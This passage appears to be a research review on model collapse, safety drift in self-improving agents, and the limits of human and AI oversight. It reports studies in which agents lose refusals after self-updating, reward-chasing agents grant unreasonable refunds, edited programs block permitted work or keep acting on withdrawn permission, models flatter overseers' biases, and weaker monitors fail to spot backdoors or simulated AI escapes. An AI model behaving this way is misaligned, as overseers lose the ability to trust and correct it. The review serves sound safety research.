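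Their condition is also only sufficient, and very strict. For n equally likely answers, it requires more than 2n²/T human examples per synthetic one. With two answers, the refund and the voucher, that means more than ten, whereas the threshold above is a quarter. With 100 answers it means more than 25,000, so the condition is no practical guide to how much data to collect. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) gives rougher advice: keep a core of human data in every round, cap the synthetic share at a level that depends on the task, and avoid very conservative sampling.

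### Keeping the old data

In the first example, the assistant threw away its old data every night. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, studied what happens if it keeps everything. They analysed linear regression, in which each model learns from labels that earlier models produced with random noise. The table gives the squared error as a multiple of the first model's:

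| Round | New data replaces old | Replaced, but with a data set that grows every round | All data kept | Real share when all data is kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 | 10% |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 | 1% |

When the model keeps all its data, the batch from round i makes up 1/i of the data at that point, so its noise adds 1/i² to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. The error therefore stays bounded even as the share of real data falls towards zero.

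Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models on simple children's stories, using stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as the real data. The error on unseen stories rose from round to round when new data replaced old, but stayed level or fell when the data accumulated. With images of faces, the error still rose slowly when the data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared.

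The ceiling depends on the noise being random. If every model's output were also biased in the same direction by an amount b, the total bias would be b(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), which reaches 4.2b after 100 rounds and 8.8b after 10,000, and keeps growing without limit. Replacing the data each round instead of accumulating it would give 99b after 100 rounds, so accumulation greatly slows this drift but doesn't stop it. Accumulation also slows learning, because each new batch is a smaller share of the data. An assistant that kept everything would take longer and longer to adopt a new refund policy.

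*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) also traces collapse to the new randomness in each round, and finds that increasing the sample size each round slows or prevents it. If the number of replies grew with the square of the round number, the expected squared error in the average reply length would stay bounded without any real data. But the assistant would have to write 10,000 times as many replies in round 100 as in round 1.

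### What counts as collapse?

Researchers still disagree about how serious model collapse is, partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

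The most pessimistic result is in *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which finds that as little as 1% synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. This doesn't contradict the bounded error under accumulation. Dohmatob and colleagues study a mixture with a fixed synthetic share p, whose synthetic part differs systematically from the real data. For very large data sets, the mixture adds an error of about

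p² × (squared difference between the two sources).

More data can't reduce this term. It is 98% of the squared difference at p = 99%, but only 0.01% at p = 1%, which an overseer with any ordinary tolerance could ignore.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the error of future frontier models won't grow without limit, because developers add data instead of replacing it. They expect models to lose rare cases, but can't say how many or how quickly. That loss may matter more to an overseer, because the average error can stay low while the assistant becomes unable to handle an unusual fraud.

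### A verifier in place of fresh data

Developers often filter synthetic data before training on it. The filter, or *verifier*, can be a person or another model, and it only has to accept or reject each example. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves for linear regression that training on filtered synthetic data can produce a better model than training on the real data alone. Rejecting implausible examples reduces random error but pulls the model towards the verifier's beliefs. In the short run, the model improves if the reduction in random error outweighs this pull.

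In the long run, if the number of accepted examples keeps growing, the model converges to the verifier's central estimate, including any error in it. Suppose the true refund limit is $50, an AI judge's estimate is $53, and the assistant starts at $45. If each round of filtering and retraining closes a fifth of the gap between the assistant's figure and the judge's, the assistant reaches $49.72 after four rounds, which is almost exactly right, but $52.91 after 20. A stricter judge would speed up the convergence but wouldn't change the endpoint. The company can only know when to stop, or that the judge needs correcting, if somebody checks against the real policy.

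Yi and colleagues tested this with a model that draws handwritten digits. It started with 500 real images, then trained for 40 rounds on the best tenth of the images it generated. Its score on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, reached 21.17, against 17.56 for a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Without this selection, the images degraded badly.

But the verifier had itself trained on those 60,000 images, so its judgements brought a lot of real data into the loop. When verifiers had trained on fewer real images, the gains stopped early or turned into losses. In a second test, on news summaries, the verifier scored each summary against one written by a person. The model improved over the first several rounds and then levelled off. A verifier can save the overseer from labelling new examples, but someone still has to supply the real images or human-written summaries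 it relies on.

### R-Few

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, measured how far a little human data can steady a language model that sets its own exercises. Their method, R-Few, builds on an earlier one called R-Zero, which uses no human examples. Two copies of a model take different roles. The *challenger* writes questions, and the *solver* tries each one several times. The solver's most common answer counts as correct. If a share p of its attempts succeed, the challenger's reward is

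1 − 2|p − ½|,

minus a penalty for repetition. It is highest for questions the solver gets right half the time.

R-Few gives human examples to both the challenger and the solver. The challenger gets between zero and five of them, chosen at random, each time it writes a question. The solver trains on them directly, with extra weight, alongside the synthetic questions. It skips questions that are too easy or too hard for it.

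The examples came from WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions from the web. The table gives average scores on nine tests for models with four and eight billion parameters. Absolute Zero learns from programming tasks that a computer can check, and SPICE takes its questions and answers from a large collection of documents.

| Method | Examples from WebInstruct | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
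| Original model | none | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | none | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | none | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| SPICE | none | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| R-Few, 1% | about 2,300 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | about 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With 5% of the examples, the larger model slightly outscored General-Reasoner, which used all of them. The smaller model remained well behind. More than half of the larger model's three-point gain over R-Zero came from two of the nine tests. At both sizes, SPICE did better than R-Few with 1% of the examples, which suggests that ordinary documents can also supply much of the outside information a self-training loop needs.

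The human examples made training steadier. Under R-Zero, a measure of the variety of the challenger's questions fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. It then rose, but mainly because the questions had become extremely long. Under R-Few, both variety and length stayed stable. Examples from one subject tended to help most in that subject, so developers could also use them to steer what the model learned. But the solver trained for only 100 steps, too few to show whether the same examples would keep a loop stable indefinitely.

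The 1% is a share of WebInstruct, not of the data the model trained on, so it isn't comparable to the 1% of decisions the employee checks. All nine tests measure mathematics and reasoning, not values, and a model could improve on them while becoming less safe. R-Few's way of marking synthetic questions would also help little with values. If the assistant wrongly believed it could disclose a customer's address, its most common answer over eight attempts would probably be wrong, and training would reinforce that answer.

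## How far do self-improving language-model agents drift, and how much supervision holds them?

To measure how much safety an agent loses by updating itself, researchers give it harmful requests or opportunities to cheat before and after the updates.

### Gradual and sudden drift

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested agents that update themselves in several ways, including by changing their own weights. Models trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which a model sets itself programming exercises, gave fewer safe answers to harmful requests after training. The team also trained two models this way for 200 steps, testing them every ten, and the share of safe answers tended to fall throughout.

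The exercises contained nothing harmful, so an overseer who read all the training data would have found nothing to correct. But the training method affected safety. One model gave safe answers 63.5% of the time after Absolute Zero's reinforcement learning, but only 52.25% when it was instead trained to copy the correct solutions from the same exercises.

Other agents keep the model's weights fixed and change what surrounds the model. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on real software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies for later use. With these notes, it solved 30 of 50 test problems instead of 23. But its refusal rate for requests to write harmful programs fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of such requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its notes as reference material raised refusals to 66.9%, recovering a little over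 a quarter of the loss.

An agent can also revise its workflow, the series of steps it follows. An agent built on Qwen2.5-72B revised its workflow for 20 rounds to get better at programming, and ended up writing three answers and picking one. Its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The final step sometimes picked a more detailed answer, which could also be more dangerous, although the new workflow looked harmless.

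Drift can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of work by a customer-service agent that remembers how customers rated its decisions, and gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable at first, then collapsed at round 60. In the preceding ten rounds, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. A growth factor estimated from the first 50 rounds would not have predicted the collapse, because a single event caused it.

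To compare seven models, the team wrote memories in which harmful shortcuts had earned the best ratings, and tested each model on 40 cases. In one run, GPT-5 took the harmful shortcut in 14 cases and Gemini-2.5-Pro in 39. Without the memories, none of the models took it. Because the team designed the memories to mislead, these figures show how easily bad memories can influence a model, but not how often an agent would collect such memories by itself.

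### How much self-updating adds

Agents also make unsafe decisions without updating themselves. To isolate the effect of updating, *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of personal assistants with the same underlying model. One assistant in each pair could rewrite its instructions, memory procedures or tools during five ordinary tasks, while the other stayed fixed. Both then took five safety tests, which checked, for example, whether they disclosed more private information than a task required.

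In 720 tests across three recent models, the self-updating assistants failed 316, or 44%, and the fixed ones failed none. The fixed assistants had no failures because the team chose the tests by searching for cases that the fixed assistant would pass and the self-updating one would fail. Across all 3,435 attempts during the search, the self-updating assistants failed 32% and the fixed ones 24%. The difference of eight percentage points is a better estimate of how much self-updating raised the failure rate, but it is probably still too high for ordinary use because the search targeted such failures.

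In the 720 selected tests, changes to tools led to failure 56% of the time, compared with 39% for changes to instructions and 37% for changes to memory. One assistant wrote a tool that didn't remove private details unless asked. Das and colleagues also built a monitor that reads an assistant's written reasoning before the answer is sent. It caught about 90% of the failures due to changed instructions or memory, but only 55% of those due to changed tools. The reasoning could look harmless even when the tool was faulty, so someone would have to check the tool itself.

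### When detecting a failure doesn't end it

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied what happens after a failure is discovered. In their experiments, a language model repeatedly edits a program that decides whether an agent has permission to act. The edits are meant to make the program use fewer resources. The language model itself doesn't change.

The original program checks permission before every action. An edited version can save money by remembering the answer and checking again only when the user's access token changes, and this version passes all the initial tests. After four rounds of editing, a new rule allowed permission to be withdrawn without changing the token. The edited program then kept acting on withdrawn permission because it had dropped the check before each action. Of 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 were unsafe under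 the new rule. Those edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to block permitted work instead, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder remained correct, as did the original program.

New tests exposed these failures, but some of the faulty programs stayed in use. In a second experiment, the system kept an archive of earlier versions and ran the one with the best score, but many scores dated from before the rule changed. After 60 edits, 22 of 48 runs were still using an unsafe program, although each of those runs had a correct one in its archive. When the team updated the scores, no run used a program that was unsafe on the original tests, and only three used one that was unsafe on an independent set. The overseer needed to repeat the tests whenever the rules changed, rather than supply new examples at a steady rate.

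An unsafe program can keep running even with up-to-date tests if every proposed replacement fails them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each made two attempts to repair the same 42 failed programs. In 14 of the 84 cases, both attempts failed the tests, and the rule to keep the current version left the unsafe program in use. Returning to the original program would have been safe every time.

With either full testing from the start or a rule for returning to an earlier version that passed current tests, the final programs were all correct and still cost over 43% less to run. That figure excludes the cost of testing, which could exceed the savings if the company used each version only briefly.

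### Varying the amount of supervision

*ANCHOR* varied how often a supervisor reviewed the agent, whereas the experiments above measured drift or tested particular safeguards. It adds another language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to Absolute Zero and R-Zero as the supervisor. The supervisor can review five phases of the work: the task, the reasoning, the plan, the output and the result of running the code. It reviews each phase with probability f.

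The supervisor points out errors, risks and wasted effort, but doesn't supply the right answer. A summary of its comments becomes part of the instructions the model reads in the following training steps.

The table shows two safety measures at f = 1. "Attack success" is an average over three tests of harmful requests, where lower is better. "Resistance" is the share of 41 cases in which the model avoids a harmful shortcut that its memories favour, as in the refund example. The Qwen2.5 models were trained with Absolute Zero and the Qwen3 models with R-Zero.

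| Model | Attack success: original | Self-trained | Supervised | Resistance: original | Self-trained | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 15.6% | 24.1% | 22.5% | 53.7% | 58.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 20.9% | 19.7% | 19.1% | 56.1% | 36.6% | 46.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 18.2% | 21.1% | 16.2% | 58.5% | 53.7% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 13.7% | 15.6% | 13.9% | 73.2% | 65.9% | 70.7% |
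| Qwen3, 4 billion | 20.1% | 16.0% | 10.0% | 56.1% | 29.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 19.2% | 12.8% | 7.9% | 61.0% | 34.1% | 73.2% |

After self-training without supervision, three of the six models were harder to attack, but five were less resistant to harmful shortcuts. Supervision improved 11 of the 12 results compared with unsupervised self-training and left the other unchanged, but only two of the six models ended up at least as safe as the original on both measures. Scores in coding and mathematics changed by less than two points.

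Some of the benefit came from written safety rules, which the team also tested without any reviews. For the largest Qwen3 model, the rules alone accounted for about a third of the fall in attack success and a quarter of the gain in resistance.

To find out how much supervision is worth having, the team varied f in steps of 0.1 for two models, the Qwen2.5-Coder with seven billion parameters and the Qwen3 with eight billion. Let s(f) be a model's average score on five measures. When supervision rises from f to f′, the relative gain per unit of supervision is

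[s(f′) − s(f)] / [s(f)(f′ − f)].

This ratio peaked at f = 0.4 for the Qwen2.5-Coder model and at f = 0.3 for the Qwen3 model. More reviews brought only limited gains up to about f = 0.8, and even smaller gains beyond that. *ANCHOR* therefore recommends a moderate review rate, which achieves most of the benefit with fewer reviews.

However, a rate of 0.3 or 0.4 is not a safety threshold. The average combines five measures (coding, mathematics, attack success, a harmfulness rating and resistance), so a gain in skill can hide a loss in safety, or the reverse. One measure could also dominate the average. At f = 1, the Qwen3 model's resistance was 39 points higher than without supervision, while none of its other percentage scores changed by more than five points. A developer with a limit on attack success would need to know how that measure alone changes with f.

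The levelling-off also makes more sense for common faults than for rare ones. Suppose a batch contains 100 tasks, the supervisor recognizes every fault in the phases it reviews, and one comment is enough to get a fault into the summary. If a fault occurs in ten of the tasks, the supervisor has a 97% chance of catching it at least once at f = 0.3, so more reviews hardly help. If it occurs in only one task, the chance is 30% and rises in proportion to f. An overseer worried about rare, irreversible mistakes shouldn't rely on the average to decide how much to check.

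Feedback on the results of running the code was the most useful. Removing it lowered scores by 14.3% on average, compared with 6.2% for feedback on reasoning, 5.2% for tasks, 3.1% for plans and 1.7% for outputs. The feedback on results consists of statistics on how many solutions in a batch worked, so it takes far less effort to produce than comments on each solution. But code that works can still be harmful, so the results alone can't replace a safety review.

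Two stronger supervisors improved on the default in 18 of 20 comparisons, mostly by small amounts. The Qwen3 model's mathematics score rose from 44.9 to 45.2 with a supervisor of 235 billion parameters, nearly eight times as many as the default. It rose to 46.7 with a supervisor of 32 billion parameters, so size wasn't the only thing that mattered.

With the default supervisor reviewing everything, each training step for the Qwen3 model took 19.3 minutes instead of 17.4. The extra time understates the added computation, because the supervisor also occupied four of the server's eight processors. The main results come from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters after at most 400 training steps. They don't show whether the same review rate would be enough for a much larger model, or for an office assistant that updates itself every night for years.

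### Bringing a model back

If the supervisor misses drift, somebody has to reverse it. The clearest figures on how many examples this takes come from research on *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated questions.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave some malicious or illegal advice in response to ordinary questions. To reverse this, the OpenAI team trained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, or 140 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, though the paper's own counts of the examples needed range from 120 to "a few hundred". The same amount of correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%.

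The recovery was less complete on a broader set of tests, where some kinds of misbehaviour hadn't returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

Wang and colleagues have an explanation for why so few examples had such a large effect. They found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that was associated with a "toxic persona" and became stronger in the misaligned models. Artificially strengthening this pattern made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Training on insecure code apparently moved the model towards a kind of character it had already learned in pretraining. Reversing that shift may take far less information than correcting thousands of separate behaviours.

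Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found an even faster recovery, but a further test cast doubt on it. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. Forty safe examples were enough to greatly reduce misaligned answers, and the second round of risky advice no longer had much effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team made their lengths similar, the second round did make the model misaligned again.

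Controlling for length clearly removed the lasting protection against further bad training. Rao and colleagues conclude that it also largely removes rapid realignment, but their evidence for this is weaker. They give no recovery rates for the matched data, and the caption of the relevant graph still describes realignment soon after the change. The difference in length was in their own data, so it doesn't show that length explains the recovery of GPT-4o.

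Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, provides a better test of whether length is the explanation. He first trained Qwen2.5-14B on an equal mixture of bad medical advice and ordinary chat, after which 28.5% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. He then continued the training for 107 steps with one of three sets of 1,712 examples, which had answers of similar length:

| Further training | Misaligned answers |
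|---|---|
| None | 28.5% |
| Ordinary chat | 14.9% |
| Correct answers to the original medical questions | 2.4% |
| Correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5% |

About half of the recovery came from further training on ordinary chat, which contained no corrections. The corrections lowered the rate by another 12.5 percentage points, which a difference in length can't explain. With only three runs per condition, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 5.8 to 19.2 points. Since correct answers to other medical questions worked just as well, an overseer may not need to find the exact examples that caused the damage.

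Epifano tested only one number of examples for this repair, so 1,712 isn't a measured minimum and doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' lower figure. He also tried changing the bad medical advice before the original training. Deleting half of it lowered the rate of misaligned answers only from 28.5% to 26.3%, while replacing the same half with correct answers lowered it to 14.1%. This suggests that if the employee finds bad decisions in the office assistant's training data, she should correct them instead of just removing them.

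A model that gives few misaligned answers to standard questions can still be misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues, whom Epifano cites, found that harmless training can remove the bad behaviour on such questions while prompts resembling the original bad examples still bring it out. Epifano didn't test for this, or check whether his repair survives further training. His repaired models' medical answers also scored more than ten points out of 100 below the original model's.

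These low numbers may not apply to drift from self-training. Shao and colleagues tried to repair an Absolute Zero model with 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe answers, but its share of safe answers rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training. The studies differ in their methods and models, and also in the problem they measure. Emergent misalignment is tested by checking for malicious answers to harmless questions, while Shao and colleagues gave the model harmful requests. When Rao and colleagues tried a standard set of harmful requests on their misaligned models, they found no strong effect. A few hundred examples may therefore reverse emergent misalignment without getting a model to refuse harmful requests again.

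Starting again from an earlier version can be easier than correcting the current one. Zhang and colleagues had language models repair 42 failed permission programs. Six rounds of editing the failed programs left 14 unsafe, while editing the original programs instead left only one. A company could similarly keep a copy of its assistant from before the drift began, though restoring it would lose whatever the assistant had learned since. The company would also have to test the old copy against today's policy, because some of the earlier programs that had passed the old tests failed once the rules changed.

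## What happens when the overseer is wrong, outmatched or short of time?

Most of the results so far are for overseers whose answers are right, or wrong only by chance. Real overseers also misremember the policy, fail to recognize subtle faults and stop reading carefully when there is too much to read. More corrections solve only some of these problems.

### Mistakes that don't average out

Suppose the office assistant has to learn how much credit to offer a customer whose parcel arrives late. The company wants it to offer $20. The employee's answers vary with a standard deviation of $10, and because she has misremembered the policy, they average $22. The assistant uses the mean of her answers. After n answers, its expected squared error is

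b² + σ²/n,

where b is her bias of $2 and σ is the standard deviation.

| Answers | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 1 | $10.20 |
| 25 | $2.83 |
| 100 | $2.24 |
| 2,500 | $2.01 |

Averaging more of her answers reduces the random error but not the bias. The two are equal after σ²/b² answers, or 25 in this case, and after that most of the error is bias. If the company will accept an error of only $1, no number of her answers is enough, and the assistant would need another source of information, such as the written policy.

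The employee's own checks won't reveal the problem, because they only measure how often the assistant's decisions differ from hers. Suppose she is wrong about 2% of refunds and the assistant's decisions differ from hers on 0.5%. The assistant's true error rate is between 1.5% and 2.5%. When it correctly decides a case that she gets wrong, she marks its decision as a mistake. A second overseer could expose her bias by deciding the same cases independently, unless he has the same bias.

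### Ashby's law

An overseer who knows the right answer also needs a way to act on it. In the 1950s the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby stated a minimum, the *law of requisite variety*. The variety of a system is the logarithm of the number of states it can be in. If V(E) is the variety of the disturbances and V(R) that of the regulator's responses, then in the version given by *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) the variety that remains in the outcome is at least

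V(E) − V(R).

Suppose the assistant can develop 16 different faults (4 bits) and the employee's software gives her four possible responses (2 bits). The difference is 2 bits, so at least four different outcomes remain possible. If she wants the same good outcome for every fault, she needs 16 responses.

The proof is by counting. With only four responses, she has to use at least one of them for four or more faults. The law assumes that different faults given the same response always lead to different outcomes, so those faults lead to at least four outcomes.

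This assumption often fails in an office. Switching the assistant off stops every fault, and restoring last week's version may repair many at once. The relevant count is therefore the number of different responses the faults require, which can be far smaller than the number of things an agent can do wrong.

Several papers from 2026 apply the law to people who oversee AI agents. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, require that

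V(human) × G ≥ V(agents),

where G is the gain from tools such as automatic triage and summaries. They point out that interactions between agents can grow with the square of the number of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs and 100 agents form 4,950, so a company that adds agents also has to improve its tools for overseeing them.

This is sensible design advice, but Telukunta and colleagues go further and argue that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically". Their formal condition doesn't support this. It requires

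H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O),

where H(A) is the entropy of the agents' behaviour, H(O) is the variety of the oversight system and H(A|O) is the entropy of the behaviour that remains once the overseer's responses are known. The right-hand side is the information that her responses carry about the agents' behaviour, which can never exceed H(O). Every overseer therefore meets the condition, even one who approves everything without looking. For her, both sides are zero.

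*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) is more cautious. It argues that a single audit is the wrong kind of oversight for agents that keep choosing new courses of action, but calls this "an application, not an information-theoretic proof". Ashby's law is a theorem about a table of disturbances, responses and outcomes. Its application to human oversight remains an analogy until someone specifies what those are.

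*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses requisite variety more broadly, to include how often and how quickly somebody can intervene and whether they would use the power they have. For example, an employee who can reject any refund but approves them all has only one response in practice.

### Judgement as a narrow channel

*The Alignment Bottleneck* calculates how much error a limited overseer must leave uncorrected. In its model, the overseer turns what she wants into a judgement, then turns the judgement into feedback, such as a rating. Each stage can pass on only a limited amount of information, and the smaller of the two limits is her capacity, C.

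Suppose that every case has M possible right answers, all equally likely, and that any other answer is an error. If C is measured in bits per case, the share of errors is at least

1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M.

With 1,024 possible answers and yes-or-no feedback, the lower bound on the error rate is 80%. Reducing the error rate to 5% takes at least 8.5 bits of feedback per case, or at least about 18 bits with a million possible answers.

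More labels don't lower this bound, but only because the paper assumes that the right answer in each case is independent of the others, so earlier cases can't help, and that the agent gets one piece of feedback per case. By contrast, when the assistant learned the refund limit, all the employee's answers were about the same number, and ten were enough to find it. The bound fits tasks in which her wishes are new each time, such as a letter whose tone depends on something only she knows.

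The paper also gives an upper bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

training error + √[(K + ln(1/δ)) / 2m],

where m is the number of examples and K measures, in nats, how far training has moved the agent from its starting point. The paper proves that the expected value of K is at most mC plus some other terms, with C now also in nats. Capacity therefore appears in both bounds. But if K is as large as this limit allows, m cancels out and the square root is at least √(C/2). One bit of capacity then adds 59 percentage points to the training error, and anything above 2.9 bits adds more than 100. The upper bound is useful only if K is much smaller than the limit.

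The two bounds also apply to the same error only if the training data come from the artificial mixture of cases used to prove the lower bound and the measure of training error matches the true one. The paper leaves measuring people's actual capacity to future work.

Its account of flattery may be more useful. An agent learns from feedback both what the overseer wants and regularities in the feedback itself, including her biases. Her capacity limits only what the agent can learn about her wishes. Once it has learned what it can about them, further training can still reduce the training error by fitting her biases, such as rating replies higher when they agree with her. The agent then gets better at pleasing her but no better at doing what she wants.

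### The cost of agreement

Even a perfectly rational overseer needs time to explain what she wants. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, models alignment as a conversation among N agents, some of them people and some AI systems. They exchange messages about M objectives until, with high probability, every two agents' estimates for each objective differ by at most ε. Nayebi proves that for some objectives and initial beliefs, every possible method needs at least on the order of

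M N² log(1/ε)

bits. Suppose one employee and one assistant have to agree on five objectives. If the group grows to ten agents and the list to ten objectives, the bound becomes 50 times as large. Reducing ε from 10% to 1% only doubles it.

The agents in this model may start with different beliefs, but they reason perfectly, have unlimited computing power and receive every message. Real agents have none of these advantages, so in the worst case they need at least as much communication. But the bound covers only the worst case, and typical objectives may be much easier to agree on. The factor N² reflects the requirement that every pair of agents agree. If nine assistants each have to agree with the employee but not with one another, only nine pairs matter instead of 45.

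Growth in proportion to M is not prohibitive in itself, but it becomes so if every possible situation has its own objective. Nayebi therefore recommends agreeing on a short list of values.

For a narrower class of methods, the bound rises to

M N² [Dν + log(1/ε)],

where D is the number of possible situations and ν measures how far apart the initial beliefs are. In these methods, the agents first work out a shared set of initial beliefs, and each bit of a message can change the relative likelihood of two situations only by a limited factor. If 20 yes-or-no facts describe a refund request, D is about a million. With ν = 0.1, the term Dν is about 100,000, while log₂(1/ε) is less than seven for ε = 1%.

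Nayebi also proves that agreement is always possible, but for three agents, five objectives, an ε of 10% and a 10% chance of failure, the proof guarantees it only within 2.7 billion messages, ignoring constants. The agents can also agree on something false. If the employee has misremembered the policy, an assistant that agrees with her is wrong about it too.

Agents with limited computing power that can only sample situations miss rare ones. Nayebi therefore advises overseers to concentrate on the cases that matter most for safety. Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 requests a day and one request in 100,000 triggers a serious fault. On average, the assistant receives such a request every ten days, but 100 random checks a day find one only every 1,000 days. If the employee knows that the fault occurs only within a particular 1% of requests, she can check all 100 of those each day and catch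 every instance.

### Overseers who are weaker than the agent

She still has to recognize the fault when she sees it. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how well weaker language models oversee stronger ones. The models played four games in which one side acted as the overseer and the other tried to get past it. The team measured general ability by each model's *Elo* rating, a system borrowed from chess, on a site where people compare models' answers. A lead of 400 points corresponds to ten wins for every loss. The table gives the overseer's estimated chance of success against an agent rated 400 points higher:

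| Game | What the overseer must do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | find the secret killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | spot a hidden fault planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | keep an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

A judge who tossed a coin would be right in half of the debates, so 51.7% is barely better than guessing.

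These figures come from curves fitted to the results of the games. They also allow for *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. They assume the best number of steps for each game. More steps make the gap in ability at each step smaller, but every step has to succeed. If each of four steps has a 90% chance of success, all four succeed only 66% of the time. If the agent has the advantage even when the overseer is equally able, a single step appears to be best.

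The kind of task matters as well as the gap. In Debate and Wargames, overseers improved with general ability, while their opponents hardly did. In Backdoor Code, stronger models gained more as attackers than as overseers, but only because they more often produced a working backdoor. Those backdoors were no harder to spot. All the overseers were AI models, and the attackers were following instructions to misbehave. The figures therefore don't show how often a person would fail to notice a fault in an ordinary assistant.

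Engels and colleagues also consider the case where a single failure means a permanent loss of control. If oversight fails with probability p at each update, the chance of still being in control after n updates is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1%, this chance falls to one half after 69 updates, which takes about ten weeks for an assistant that updates itself every night and two weeks for one that updates every five hours. Updating less often would slow this decline even if the overseer did not improve.

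### Why a second look may not help

Suppose one review catches half of all faults. If further reviews succeed or fail independently, each one halves the number missed. But suppose instead that 40% of the faults look harmless to every reviewer, and that each review catches five-sixths of the others. A single review still catches half, but repeating it achieves little:

| Reviews of each case | Missed, if reviews are independent | Missed, if 40% of faults look harmless |
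|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 42% |
| 5 | 3% | 40% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 40% |

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the dangerous commands caught by human reviewers with those caught by an automated classifier. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. In a test with 1,053 paid testers, one of the requests each tester saw was secretly for a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it only 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. At their average rate they would have caught about 16, so the two tended to miss the same commands. Adding the testers' reviews to the classifier's would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

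When reviewers miss most faults, a majority vote catches fewer than a single reviewer would. If three independent reviewers each catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, a majority of them catches only 5%. If any one of them can block a command, they catch 36%, but they also block more harmless commands.

More frequent requests can also make each review less careful. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If they caught 17% in the first 50 requests and 5% in the next 50, doubling the number of reviews from 50 to 100 would catch only about 30% more dangerous commands. The testers might have been more careful on their own projects, and the figures come from a company explaining a change to its product.

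### How often do people check AI agents?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Some of its figures describe Claude Code, where a turn is the work the agent does before it stops. Others describe tool calls, such as running a program, made by agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models.

| Measure | Rate |
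|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions with all actions approved automatically, newer users | about 20% |
| The same, after 750 sessions | over 40% |
| Claude Code turns that the user interrupts, newer users | 5% |
| The same, experienced users | about 9% |
| Tool calls that appear to involve a person in some way | 73% |
| The same, simplest tasks | 87% |
| The same, most complex tasks | 67% |
| Actions that appear irreversible | 0.8% |

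As people gain experience, they approve fewer actions individually and interrupt more often. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to watching for trouble. On complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it. Claude itself did the classifying, and Anthropic can't see whether its customers review an agent's work afterward.

These rates look high beside some of the theoretical ones, such as the office example, where checking 1% of decisions was enough to hold the error at 2% while the policy changed slowly. But the theoretical rates count correct answers, and a person's involvement often doesn't supply one. About a third of interruptions (32%) provide corrections or missing technical context. If that share holds for experienced users, even they interrupt Claude Code to correct it on only about 3% of turns, though they can also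 correct it after it finishes.

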